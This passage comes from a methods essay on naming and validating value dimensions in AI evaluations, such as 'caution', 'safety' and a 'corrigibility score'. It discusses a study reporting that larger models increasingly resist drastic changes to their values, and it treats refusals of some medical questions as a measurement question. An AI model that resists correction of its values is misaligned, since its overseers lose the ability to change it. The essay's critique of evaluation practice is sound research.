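The same could be true of "values safety". Training might give a model hundreds of separate habits, such as adding a warning about doses or declining to name a poison. If each safety test draws on many of these habits, a general factor will appear even when the model has no general concern for safety.

Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that science depends on things nobody observes directly, such as gravity, and that treating them as real is often justified. Burden requires that researchers share an understanding of what the construct means and that its measure is valid, and puts particular weight on whether it predicts future behaviour.

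Prediction is a reasonable condition, but it does not settle what is causing the behaviour. In Thomson's model, the general factor predicts scores on new tests perfectly well. *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor* (2020) argues that researchers can test the causal claim separately, and should not presume it because a factor model fits. One such test follows from the factor model itself. If some other variable z is related to the items only through the factor f, then for an item with loading Lᵢ

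cov(xᵢ, z) = Lᵢ cov(f, z)

The effect on each item must therefore be proportional to its loading. Suppose z is an instruction to be careful, and two items have loadings of 0.8 and 0.4 on "caution". If the instruction works by raising caution, it should shift the first item by twice as many standard deviations as the second. A clearly different ratio would be evidence against a single underlying cause. Passing this test with one instruction is only weak evidence for the factor, but consistent results across many different interventions would be a good reason to take it seriously.

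A third position is to claim less for the label. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, describe a deflationary view of the general factor of intelligence, on which "g" is shorthand for the correlations among tests and explains nothing. A researcher who used the label "caution" in the same way would not need evidence about causes.

People seldom keep using a label only as shorthand. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe this kind of drift in definitions of artificial general intelligence, some of which begin as a neutral shared vocabulary and come to include judgements about which abilities matter. Someone who says that a model refused a request *because* it is cautious is no longer using "cautious" as shorthand. The deflationary view works for a column heading in a table, but not for a sentence that explains behaviour or predicts it in new settings.

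Whichever view researchers take, they need to define the label before the analysis. *Constructed measures and causal inference* (2020) criticises the habit of proposing items, running a factor analysis and assuming the meaning of the construct will become clear. Without a definition, two teams that both measure "safety" cannot tell whether they disagree about the models or about what "safety" means.

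### Which end of the scale is good?

The sign of a factor is arbitrary, but many names imply that one end is better. A researcher could call component 2 "caution" and rank the models that refuse most at the top, or reverse every score, call it "helpfulness", and rank the same models at the bottom. Philosophers call concepts like these thick because they describe and evaluate at the same time. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that intelligence is a thick concept, and that anyone who measures such a concept builds values into the measure. Often neither end is good, since most people would want a model to refuse some medical questions but not all.

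A clear example is the "corrigibility score" in *Utility Engineering*, which is meant to measure a model's willingness to let its values change. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, then checked whether the model ranked the more drastic reversals lower. Larger models did so more strongly, which they present as a worrying loss of corrigibility. But one example of a drastic reversal is coming to prefer an asteroid strike to a fall in poverty. A model that ranks this future low may be resisting human control, or it may think the change would be bad. Calling the low ranking a lack of corrigibility makes it a fault in either case, though the same ranking would seem a merit if it were called "value stability".

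The choice of zero point for a political scale can also affect how developers train a model. After labelling models politically biased, Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and they report that its political bias fell. "Less biased" here means closer to that assembly, in which Llama 3.3 70B played six citizens per question. The researchers drew the citizens' backgrounds from US census data but made each one a Democrat or a Republican with equal probability, so there were no independents. They also instructed the Democrats not to take far-left positions and the Republicans not to take moderate ones. They may have been trying to correct a lean in the model playing the citizens, but these instructions also move the point that counts as unbiased.

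A company that advertises a politically neutral model, or a government that will buy only neutral models, has to choose a zero point too. It could be the average voter, the midpoint between two parties, or a refusal to take sides, and a model that meets one of these standards may fail the others. A requirement about behaviour is easier to check. For example, a buyer could ask for equally good arguments for and against a bill and have people from both parties rate them. That would support the claim that the model argues both sides well, without any claim about what it believes.

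Companies also publish value labels for their own models. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic's reports on several Claude models include tests of which tasks a model chooses, scored on harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency. Harmlessness and helpfulness are names for good qualities, while the other three are closer to descriptions of the task. A model that picks harmless tasks in such a test has shown a preference among tasks, but finding out whether it will avoid harm when a user insists requires a different test.

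### A reporting checklist

A study that gives a dimension a value or stance label should:

- Show the items with the largest loadings at both ends, so that readers can propose other names.
- Define the label, and say in advance which results would count against it.
- Repeat the measurement with new wordings, new models and other answer formats, including one that lets the model express no preference.
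- Report how the scores relate to an external criterion and to the closest rival concept, with intervals for both.
- Show that an intervention changes the named property more than its rivals, if the label is supposed to explain behaviour.
- Report what the model does when acting on the supposed value costs it something.
- Say who decided which end of the scale is good, and what a score of zero means.

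A neutral name such as "component 2" is better when two labels fit the loadings equally well, when the only evidence is the data that produced the dimension, or when the models' ranking changes with the answer format. If an external criterion confirms the behaviour but its cause is unknown, the name should describe the behaviour, for example "declines more medical questions".
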